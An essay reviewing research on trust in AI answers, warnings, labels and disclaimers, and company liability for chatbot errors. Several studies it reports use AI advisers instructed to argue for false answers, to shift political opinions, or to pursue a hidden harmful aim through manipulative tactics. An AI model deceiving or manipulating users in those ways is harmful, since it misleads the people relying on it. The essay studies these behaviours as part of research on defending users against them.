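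### When a warning also lowers belief in the truth

A reader who believed nothing would avoid every falsehood but also miss every true report. Researchers therefore measure not only belief in falsehoods but also discernment, the ability to believe true claims more than false ones. A common measure of discernment is the percentage of true claims people believe minus the percentage of false claims they believe.

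Suppose readers believe 80 of every 100 true headlines and 40 of every 100 false ones. After seeing a notice that many online stories are misleading, they believe 70 of the true headlines and 30 of the false ones. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 40 points both before and after the notice, so readers believe less but are no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A study of false headlines alone would show only that the warning cut belief in them by a quarter.

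Whether this helps them depends on what they usually read. A reader makes a mistake if she believes a false headline or rejects a true one:

| Headlines in 100 that are true | Mistakes before the warning | Mistakes after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 22 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 38 | 30 |

The same warning thus helps someone who reads mostly hoaxes and harms someone who reads mostly accurate news. The table counts both kinds of mistake equally, but one is often worse than the other. For example, disbelieving a true report that the tap water is contaminated can be much worse than believing a false story about a film star.

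Experiments typically show participants about as many false headlines as true ones, a far higher share of false headlines than most people see in their news. Judging a warning by the number of correct answers would therefore overstate its benefit outside the laboratory.

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) reports a survey experiment with 2,994 Americans, some of whom saw a general warning about misleading articles on social media. The warning slightly reduced belief in false headlines, but it also reduced belief in true ones.

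Labels on individual headlines worked better than a general warning. Without a label, 29% of participants rated a false headline as somewhat or very accurate, compared with 19% when it was labelled "Disputed" and 16% when it was labelled "Rated false". These labels did not change how accurate participants thought the unlabelled headlines were. Readers can see from a label which statement to doubt, whereas after a general warning they have to work this out themselves. However, somebody has to check each headline before it can be labelled.

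*Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) reports similar results from three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments tested fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, and news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones. News coverage that keeps stressing how common misinformation is can therefore damage confidence in accurate reporting.

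Disclosures that accompany good advice can also reduce trust in it. Sah and Feiler (2020) studied this in six experiments with 1,766 participants, reported in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*. They call the loss of trust a "disclosure penalty" and say it can lead people to disregard advice they should have taken. Estimators in the house-price study discounted conflicted advice too little, but clients whose adviser is honest despite a conflict can discount it too much.

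People may err on the side of doubt even without a warning. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, combined the results of 67 articles with about 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A warning that lowers belief in everything therefore adds to the more common mistake, which is doubting true news.

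Some interventions avoid this. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 Americans tips for spotting false news, tips for recognising reliable news, or both. All three improved people's ability to tell true news from false. The tips about reliable news did so mainly by increasing belief in true stories, and they also raised trust in traditional media. The combined tips worked best when three quarters of the stories were true, the most realistic mix the researchers tested.

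## What users expect of AI systems and how far they rely on them

Many people use AI systems to find things out but say they don't trust the answers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Another 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. Yet 51% had used AI tools to research a topic they were curious about.

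At least 30% of adults had used AI for research without trusting it most or almost all of the time, since 51% had used it for research and only 21% trusted it that often. Use grew despite this distrust. In April 2025, when Quinnipiac University (2025) asked the same question about trust, 37% had used AI for research and 22% trusted it most or almost all of the time.

### What the surveys ask about

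People can distrust AI for different reasons, and their survey answers depend on which reason a question brings to mind. In Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. A voter might say this because she expects AI to slant its answers about politics, even if she thinks it is usually right about chemistry.

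*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. But 28% said that using chatbots made them better informed, and only 5% said it made them less well informed. About half of the adults didn't use chatbots, so that 28% amounts to more than half of the users.

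ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted AI developers only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. Someone can doubt the developers' motives in this way and still think that their products make few mistakes.

Some users do not expect AI systems to make errors at all. In 2026 the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body, published a nationally representative British survey by Ipsos. The Brussels Times reported that 37% of respondents did not realise that AI can make errors. Press Gazette reported more narrowly that 37% did not realise that AI tools sometimes fabricate information or sources. A person might know that a chatbot can get a date wrong but not that it can cite an article that does not exist. The association has an interest in showing that people trust AI answers too much, because publishers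 lose readers to them.

### Whether people distrust AI too much

Whether 21% is too low depends on how often the answers are wrong, which in turn depends on what counts as wrong. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union asked journalists at 22 public broadcasters to judge answers about the news from four AI assistants. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 20% of the answers contained a significant factual inaccuracy, and 45% had a significant problem of some kind, such as poor sourcing or missing context. The Express Tribune (2025) adds that 81% had at least a minor problem.

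People could reasonably reply to Quinnipiac's question differently depending on which of these figures they use. Someone who cares only about serious factual errors could trust about 80% of the answers, and could reasonably reply "most of the time". If she also wants sound sources and enough context, the share falls to 55%. If she wants answers with no faults, it falls to 19%, and "hardly ever" becomes a reasonable reply.

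The test covered only news, which is difficult because the facts keep changing. Companies have since replaced the models, so the error rates may be lower now. The consumer organisation Which? also found inaccurate, unclear and risky advice when it put 40 questions on topics such as personal finance, law and health to six AI tools. These results give more reason to think that people direct their distrust at the wrong things, but they do not show that the public's overall level of distrust is badly wrong.

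In the publishers' survey, 90% of users said they would believe a chatbot's answer if they recognised the cited source as trustworthy, compared with 10% if they recognised it as untrustworthy and 25% if it was neither, The Brussels Times reports. But sourcing was the most common significant problem in the broadcasters' test, affecting 31% of answers. Some of these answers attributed a claim to the wrong source or misrepresented what the source had reported. A citation to a familiar source is therefore weaker evidence for an answer than most users think, unless they open the link. Only about one in four do, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*.

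General distrust of "AI" also does not account for differences between products. DW reports that 72% of the answers from Google's Gemini had significant sourcing problems. The average for the other three assistants was about 17%, assuming all four gave the same number of answers.

Press Gazette describes a BBC survey in which 35% of British adults agreed that the news outlet named in an AI answer should be responsible for the answer's errors. An outlet can therefore lose trust because of an error it did not publish.

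### Advisers that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured what people do when an AI system contradicts them, which surveys can't show.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard, and students got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer.

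The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

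| Experiment | Feedback | Followed adviser that had always been right | Followed adviser that had been right half the time | Followed adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure of last answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participants unsure of last answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants sure of last answer, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participants sure of last answer, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
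| 4: participants sure of last answer, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: participants sure of last answer, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, participants followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference. In the third experiment, participants without feedback followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often, at 48% against 38%, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

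In the first experiment, 61% of students switched their last answer, but they were so unsure of it that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. The third experiment is a harder test, because its 420 students were on average 95% confident in their last answer, which was correct. After four rounds of feedback on an adviser that was always wrong, 21% still switched, which was not significantly more than chance.

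In the same experiment, the adviser talked 67% of the students who had seen it get four questions right out of a correct answer, which shows how an adviser can exploit a good record. But these students had some reason to give way, because the feedback had also shown them that they were wrong about two of those four questions, although they had felt sure of all four.

The consent form told participants that the study required some deception, and the instructions said that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Because everyone received the same wording, the experiments cannot show whether these warnings made people more careful. Participants still followed the adviser, perhaps because they did not know which statements were false, like participants who authorise deception in other studies.

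### Why distrust did not form without feedback

The design of the experiments explains part of the result. Suppose a student feels sure of her first four answers but is right about only two. An adviser that is always right will agree with her on those two and contradict her on the others. An adviser that is always wrong will do the reverse. Either way, the adviser agrees with her twice and disagrees twice, so unless someone tells her the correct answers, she can distinguish the two advisers only by the quality of their arguments.

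The experiments by Jones and colleagues may exaggerate how hard it is to spot a bad adviser, because they used questions chosen to mislead people. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. In everyday life, people are right about most of the things they feel sure of, so they usually have better evidence for judging an adviser. If a chatbot gets a user's own street or profession wrong, for example, the user has reason to doubt its other answers. But people often ask chatbots about things they know little about, and they may never find out whether the answers were right.

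The arguments gave participants some help in rejecting false answers. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, an adviser that was always right persuaded participants 83% of the time when it contradicted them, compared with 53% for one that was always wrong. But on the last question, participants followed both advisers about equally often.

Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt confident enough to keep their own answers, but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This explanation is sensible, because a person who disagrees with a friend about one fact doesn't usually decide that the friend is a bad source. She would need to know she was right before counting the disagreement against him.

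Even participants who received feedback could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser rated the chance that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that somebody had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The distinction matters because a system set up to mislead its users may lie even about easy questions.

Several features of the study limit what it shows about ordinary use. The researchers did not pay participants for correct answers, measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, and told the models which side to argue. A chatbot that makes mistakes by accident might argue for them less persuasively or express some uncertainty.

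### AI advisers compared with human ones

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was another participant in some conversations and GPT-5 in the rest. Over all five conversations, decision-makers' final answers matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. The gap already existed in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. When the first adviser disagreed with them, 83% of participants with an AI adviser followed its advice, compared with 50% of those with a human adviser.

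Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes. The polls seem to contradict this, but they asked about AI in general, whereas the instructions in this experiment mentioned only "an advisor". Even so, 94% of those who had talked to the AI recognised afterwards that it was an AI.

The human advisers were also weak competition for the AI. The researchers drew them from the same pool as the people they advised and assigned them answers at random, so they often had to defend a claim they knew little about. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. When arguing for a true answer, the human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with 5% for the AI. A doctor or a physics teacher might have done much better.

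A good record made participants more likely to follow an AI adviser but not a human one. They followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues think the human advisers may have lost the benefit of a good record by explaining correct answers badly.

### Users' confidence in the answers

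Talking to an adviser can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) examines a related problem. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can use to estimate its confidence, but users normally see only the text. If a model presents an answer with a probability of 95% and another with a probability of 60% in the same assured prose, readers will tend to believe them equally.

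Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between users' confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence. Users who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, the gap narrowed and users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

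A user who knows only how often an AI system is wrong has to discount all its answers equally. To judge them individually, she needs some sign of which ones are doubtful, and fluent prose hides such signs.

### Whether people who distrust AI resist it better

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked at whether people's opinion of AI predicts how much it can change their minds. Participants first rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they generally trusted new AI technologies like ChatGPT. They then described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After that, they either discussed the theory with an AI model that argued against it or discussed an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs.

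Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust went with a 2.1-point larger drop in belief. If the relationship is linear, the drop would be about 8.5 points larger for someone who agreed with the statement than for someone who disagreed. But people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their confidence in the theory by 10.7 points more than similar people in the comparison group.

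Costello and colleagues did this analysis after the fact and did not assign people to trust or distrust AI. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect their responses, such as their attitude to experts or their interest in argument. To separate the effect of distrust from these differences, researchers have to manipulate distrust, as they do in experiments with warnings and labels.

The study may also miss one way that distrust protects people. Everyone in it had agreed to take part and talked to the AI they were assigned. Outside an experiment, people who distrust chatbots can avoid them, and then no chatbot will persuade them of anything, true or false.

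The content of the conversations helps to explain why distrust made so little difference, since a listener who doubts a source can still consider its arguments on their merits. In another experiment, ordinary conversations lowered belief by 10.9 points, but the drop was only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning.

An argument protects a doubtful listener only if she can judge it. Jones and colleagues found that participants who were 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. At 90% confidence, true answers were more persuasive by about 17 percentage points. People who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowing more about a subject were not.

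### How people rely on systems they say they distrust

A user can rely on an AI system without trusting it, and this is not inconsistent, because checking takes time and a wrong answer often does little harm. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is wrong about one question in five, and checking an answer takes three minutes. If an error would waste ten minutes of her time, the expected loss from not checking is two minutes, so she does better to accept the answer. If an error would waste two hours, the expected loss is 24 minutes, and she should check.

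But she may underestimate the error rate, and she may not realise what is at stake. A confident answer about how a tax rule applies can look as harmless as one about the date of a film.

The publishers' survey suggests that AI answers make people less likely to check sources. According to The Brussels Times, 41% of users were willing to click on a source when they saw ordinary search results, 34% in Google's AI search mode and 26% when a chatbot supplied the links. About a third of those who completely distrusted the cited sources said they would look no further, a similar share to those who completely trusted them. Some of those who distrusted the sources may have rejected the answer and given up.

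Reasons can also make an answer harder to resist. In the third of Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, 17% of them changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A user may think AI is generally unreliable but still find that a particular explanation makes sense.

People also trust AI more for some tasks than for others. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. ABC News cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 56% of people who regularly got health information from AI were confident that they could tell what was true. Pew Research Center found that among people who got news from chatbots, 24% said it was easy to tell what was true and 33% said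 it was difficult. The questions are not identical, but a user who doubts the news a chatbot gives her may well believe its health information.

This can be sensible, because systems are better at some subjects than others. But people who feel able to spot errors may still miss them, and people may rarely discover which medical answers were wrong. Someone who says she can trust AI "only some of the time" still has to decide whether to trust each answer.

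Even when people can clearly see an adviser's record, it may not determine whether they follow its advice. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students whose adviser had been wrong four times out of four rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had just adopted its last answer. The students were very unsure of their own answers, and only the adviser offered an explanation in the conversation.

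## Whether warnings and labels change what users believe from an AI system

People who distrust AI are only somewhat harder for it to persuade, but this correlation does not show how giving users a reason for distrust would affect them. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning who sees a warning or label. Some of the notices tested warn that the system may have a motive to mislead, others that it makes mistakes or only that an AI wrote the text. A few mark a particular answer or sentence as doubtful.

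### A warning that the model may have a motive

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence notice. In it, they told readers that language models sound confident but are not always accurate or balanced, and that besides making honest mistakes, models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". They added that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that its answers may emphasise one side of an issue.

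In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political topic, and a randomly chosen group of them then read the notice. Everyone then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their opinion, and answered the same questions again. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage, with Grok 4.5.

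Across both experiments, people who had read a warning changed their opinions 48% less than people who had not. The difference was 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment. It was 3.2 points for the same notice in the second, but that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

"About half" is a rough figure. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, or about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who saw no warning. The two methods weight topics differently depending on how much the model changed opinions on them. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. This does not bias the comparison between warned and unwarned people, but it makes the percentage harder to interpret.

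The warnings had no significant effect on general trust in AI, which was 0.8 points out of 100 lower than in the group without a warning. Participants apparently resisted what the AI said in this conversation without thinking much worse of AI as a whole.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which position the model would argue for, for example that it had instructions to make them agree that the country would have many fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. This reduced the change by 3.5 points, hardly more than the general notice did. Participants could probably tell the model's position once it started arguing, so the extra detail added little. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two notices.

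Orchinik and Rand measured political attitudes on questions where both sides have reasonable arguments. They leave open whether a warning would protect factual beliefs equally well, and whether it would weaken persuasion that does people good, such as an accurate case against a conspiracy theory. Every model in their experiments was instructed to persuade, so a user who resisted all of the models would look well protected.

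The notice mentions honest mistakes as well as motives, and no group read about mistakes alone, so the experiments cannot show which part caused the effect. Warned participants may also have reported less change because they did not want to look gullible. The first experiment guards against this a little, since one of its five measures was choosing which of two organisations would receive a $100 donation. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

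### Reminders that a system can make mistakes

The notices users usually see under a chat window mention only mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people deal with false answers from AI systems and found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have "the weakest and most mixed effects".

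Kıyak and colleagues studied medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Showing some of them the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that measures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. This second result is almost the reverse of what Orchinik and Rand found.

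A warning can fail at several points between the notice and the decision. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. Suppose an employee asks her company's chatbot how many days of leave she has left. She may doubt the answer but not look up the policy, or look it up and misread it. She may also reject a correct answer without checking it. Most of the studies they reviewed recorded only whether people relied on the answer, so when a warning had no effect, it is unclear whether users ignored it or believed it but were too busy to act.

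Todkar (2026) claims in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can backfire because some readers take them as a sign of honesty. The evidence is thin. Fifty-two people, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings for short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top.

For the main measure, participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for bold disclaimers and 3.12 where there was no disclaimer. Because people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer they never saw, the ratings are a poor guide to the influence of disclaimers they did see. The ratings also don't measure caution, since a disclaimer that reassured readers would have influenced them too. The idea that disclaimers make an AI seem honest rests on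 open-ended comments, including one from a respondent who had more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Disclaimers may well have this effect, and people sometimes react the same way to human advisers who disclose a conflict of interest, but this study cannot show how often it happens.

More specific information about errors looks more promising. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues report a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who were given descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. A user who knows that a chatbot often invents page numbers can check just those, but she wouldn't know what to check from a general warning like "this system can make mistakes." Blanchard and colleagues add that there is still little evidence of this kind.

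### Labels that name an AI as the author

Several proposed laws would require labels on AI-written text. Such a label doesn't indicate whether the text is reliable, so readers have to decide for themselves whether to doubt it because an AI wrote it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and showed a third group no label.

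The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points out of 100. Adding an AI label changed support by 0.1 points, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about two points. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the messages were. Inattention cannot explain these results, since 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

The result applies most clearly to messages that, like these, give evidence and cite experts, because readers can weigh evidence whoever collected it. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have added as much credibility as the word "AI" took away. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which most people had no firm views. Older participants, however, reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

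Other studies have found that people think less of a message when they believe it came from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, and another in which they disliked vaccine messages with an AI label. But people may still be persuaded by an argument they judge unpersuasive. In a third study from the survey, readers who learned that advice came from an AI thought its source less competent, yet they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. Labels seem to change people's opinion of the author more easily than their opinion of the subject.

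When a label does create doubt, the doubt can be misplaced. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people distrusted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers assuming that the AI had written the headlines without human help.

### Signals about a particular answer

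Marks on individual answers could in principle tell users which answers to doubt, which a general notice cannot do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such marks on 5,151 American AI users in *When Should I Trust This?*. Each person saw one screenshot in which a chatbot answered a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug for high blood pressure. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day when the correct dose was 100 mg.

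Some screenshots also included a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%" under the answer, or a sentence advising the user to double-check. People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, giving them average ratings of 3.78 and 3.63. Signs of confidence had an equally small effect, with average ratings of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. That effect did not depend significantly on whether the answer was correct, so a high-confidence mark raised belief in a dangerous dose about as much as in a safe one.

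How much such a mark helps therefore depends on how often it is right. If every correct answer carried a high-confidence mark and every wrong answer a low one, the two effects would add up, and the gap between users' ratings of correct and wrong answers would grow from 0.15 to about 0.3 points. If the marks were reversed, the effects would cancel out and users would rate them about equally.

Users also disagree about what the marks mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people and found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer matched its source. One participant thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she would not need to. A user like her relies on the mark instead of checking the answer, although the mark should help her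 plan that check.

The experiment probably understates what a good indicator could do, because participants saw a single picture, had no decision to make, and could not open any of the sources. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot, as expected, since they no longer needed a hint.

A system can also express doubt in its wording. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, before and after reading an AI's message about each. The researchers had instructed a language model to write the messages in three tones. Hesitant messages contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", confident ones contained words such as "undoubtedly", and neutral ones contained neither.

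On a scale of 0 to 100, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after hesitant messages, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after confident ones. Hesitation reduced the AI's influence by about a third compared with a neutral tone, and confident messages were no more persuasive than neutral ones. The researchers also noticed that the model used the neutral tone by default, so a chatbot's ordinary prose may already be its most persuasive.

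The AI was always right in the factual part of the experiment, so hesitant wording did harm by keeping people from moving as far towards the truth as they otherwise would have. Such wording would help if the system used it only when it was likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that users distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the wording matched the model's own confidence.

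Bo, Wan and Anderson found in 2025 that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject correct ones more often, according to Warren and colleagues.

### Exposing manipulation during a conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) showed users in real time what a manipulative chatbot was doing. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice on an everyday topic from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim. For instance, someone who asked about managing money might get an agent that steered people towards risky decisions.

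About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the agent's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, every reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a small tag identifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on the tag saw the manipulative phrase and an explanation of the tactic and its aim.

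Users of the ordinary window moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the agent promoted, compared with 3.3 points for users of DISARM. DISARM users also agreed less that the agent had good intentions, averaging 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 in the other group.

DISARM changed users' opinions of the agent more than their plans or beliefs. Measured in standard deviations, so that different scales can be compared, it lowered ratings of the agent's ethics by 0.85 and of its intentions by 0.84. It lowered users' intention to act on at least some of the advice by 0.52, and its effect on the belief itself was 0.50. This is not necessarily a failure, because people can think an adviser unethical and still find one of his suggestions useful. But a study that measured only users' opinions of the agent would have overestimated how much the interface protected them.

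In the transcripts, people with DISARM went along with the agent without resistance in about 40% of their messages, argued with what it said in 28%, and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often also moved further towards the agent's aim, although Smith and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation.

The tags were more accurate than a real product's could be, because the researchers had the agent choose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. An independent tool would have to recognise manipulation from the text alone. When two of the researchers tried this on 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an automatic classifier hardly agreed with them. A tool this error-prone would miss some manipulation and put warning tags on honest advice.

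By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed that the agent was manipulative, both groups had less trust in AI assistants in general. Learning that one has just spent ten minutes with a manipulative model apparently lowers general trust, while a short notice that models can manipulate may leave it unchanged, as it did in Orchinik and Rand's study.

### Why a motive may matter more than a risk of error

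The two interventions that reduced the AI's influence most, the notice about motives and DISARM, both told users that the system might be trying to change their minds. One possible explanation comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a user has no idea which of two answers is correct and thinks a chatbot is right 95% of the time. After it answers, she will be 95% confident in its answer. If a notice about mistakes convinces her that it is right only 90% of the time, her confidence will be 90% instead, a difference that seldom changes what she does.

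Now suppose she learns that someone instructed the model to defend this answer regardless of the facts. The model would then give the same answer whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50% unless its arguments persuade her on their merits. She should also give those arguments less weight, because a model with such instructions will leave out the arguments for the other side.

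Many users also learn nothing new from a reminder about mistakes, since most people in the British publishers' survey already knew that AI can make errors. Far fewer may have considered that a company or a campaign can tell a chatbot which opinion to promote. If so, a warning about motive will become somewhat less effective as more people learn this.

Repetition could weaken any of these notices. Participants in the political experiments read theirs once, just before the conversation it concerned, whereas regular chatbot users see the same line under the window every day. None of these experiments followed users for weeks, so they don't show how quickly the effect of a motive warning fades. Interviews that Smith and colleagues held with 12 people while designing DISARM suggest that placement matters. The interviewees rarely used a permanent panel beside the chat and described it as overwhelming,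 but they did engage with tags attached to individual replies.

Warnings may also affect attitudes and factual beliefs differently. Someone who suspects a chatbot of pushing a view on housing can fall back on the view she already had, but someone who asks about a drug dose often has no prior belief and is left without an answer if she discounts the chatbot's. Messages in the experiment by Wu and colleagues moved people by 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 points on opinions. This gives some reason to expect that a warning would protect people less well on facts, but no one has yet tested the motive notice on factual claims.

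### Whether any of this improves discernment

A notice that makes users believe everything less does not help them tell true answers from false ones. Researchers have to show people both kinds of answer to measure discernment, but most of these experiments showed only one.

| Study | What users learned | Main outcome | Could it measure discernment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | The model may have a motive | Political attitudes | No, every model tried to persuade |
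| Todkar | The information may be inaccurate | Reported influence of the disclaimer | No |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Support for policies | No, the researchers had corrected every message |
| Wu and colleagues | The AI is hesitant or confident | Change in belief | No, the AI was always right on facts |
| Smith and colleagues | This reply uses a manipulative tactic | Change in belief | No, every agent was manipulative |
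| Warren and colleagues | The system has high or low confidence in this answer | Perceived accuracy | Yes, and the marks worked alike on right and wrong answers |

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted it more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. A warning that only lowers trust would probably do the opposite, so whether it helped or harmed users overall would depend on how often the chatbot is right.

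The notice about motives might reduce the influence of misleading answers more than that of honest ones, since honest answers to practical questions give users little reason to suspect a motive. To test this, researchers would have to assign the notice at random and have some participants talk to a model that argues for true answers and others to one that argues for false answers. Jones and colleagues used both kinds of model but gave all participants the same warning.

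## Whether a disclaimer excuses an AI system's false statements

A disclaimer may be useful to the company that displays it even if it doesn't change what users believe. When an answer turns out to be false, the company can point to its written warning to expect mistakes. Jackall's executive could only appeal to what everyone supposedly knew about his firm.

Suppose a car dealer stops describing his cars to buyers and instead has a language model answer their questions on a screen, using photographs and repair records. He knows the model sometimes describes a damaged car as sound, but he can't tell when. A sign beside the screen reads "This assistant can make mistakes." One answer describes a car with a bent frame as sound, and a buyer relies on it and buys the car. The dealer has not lied to her, because he had no belief about that car. Whether the sign excuses him depends partly on whose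 statement the answer was.

### Who makes the statement

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can assert anything, and Thormann (2026) sets out the main positions. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that models predict the next piece of text without understanding or any intention to communicate. Shanahan and colleagues described the output as role play. If either view is right, a model cannot lie. Other philosophers think that models could have beliefs and intentions, either because this is the best way to interpret their behaviour or because their internal states represent the world in the right way. A model could then lie, but an ordinary mistake would not be a lie.

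Even if the model asserts nothing, somebody may be answerable for its output. The dealer chose the screen, put it where buyers ask about cars, and profits from the sales. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for wrong information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal thought the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

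The published headnotes to a German court ruling, LG München I (2026), treat AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, as Google's own content. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court reasoned that Google alone influences the system and its algorithms.

This seems the right starting point for the moral question too. A company can be responsible for a false statement that none of its staff chose or even read. But that responsibility does not make the company guilty of lying, and if it did not know an answer was false, it has a better excuse than a dealer who has seen the bent frame.

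### Deception without an intention to deceive

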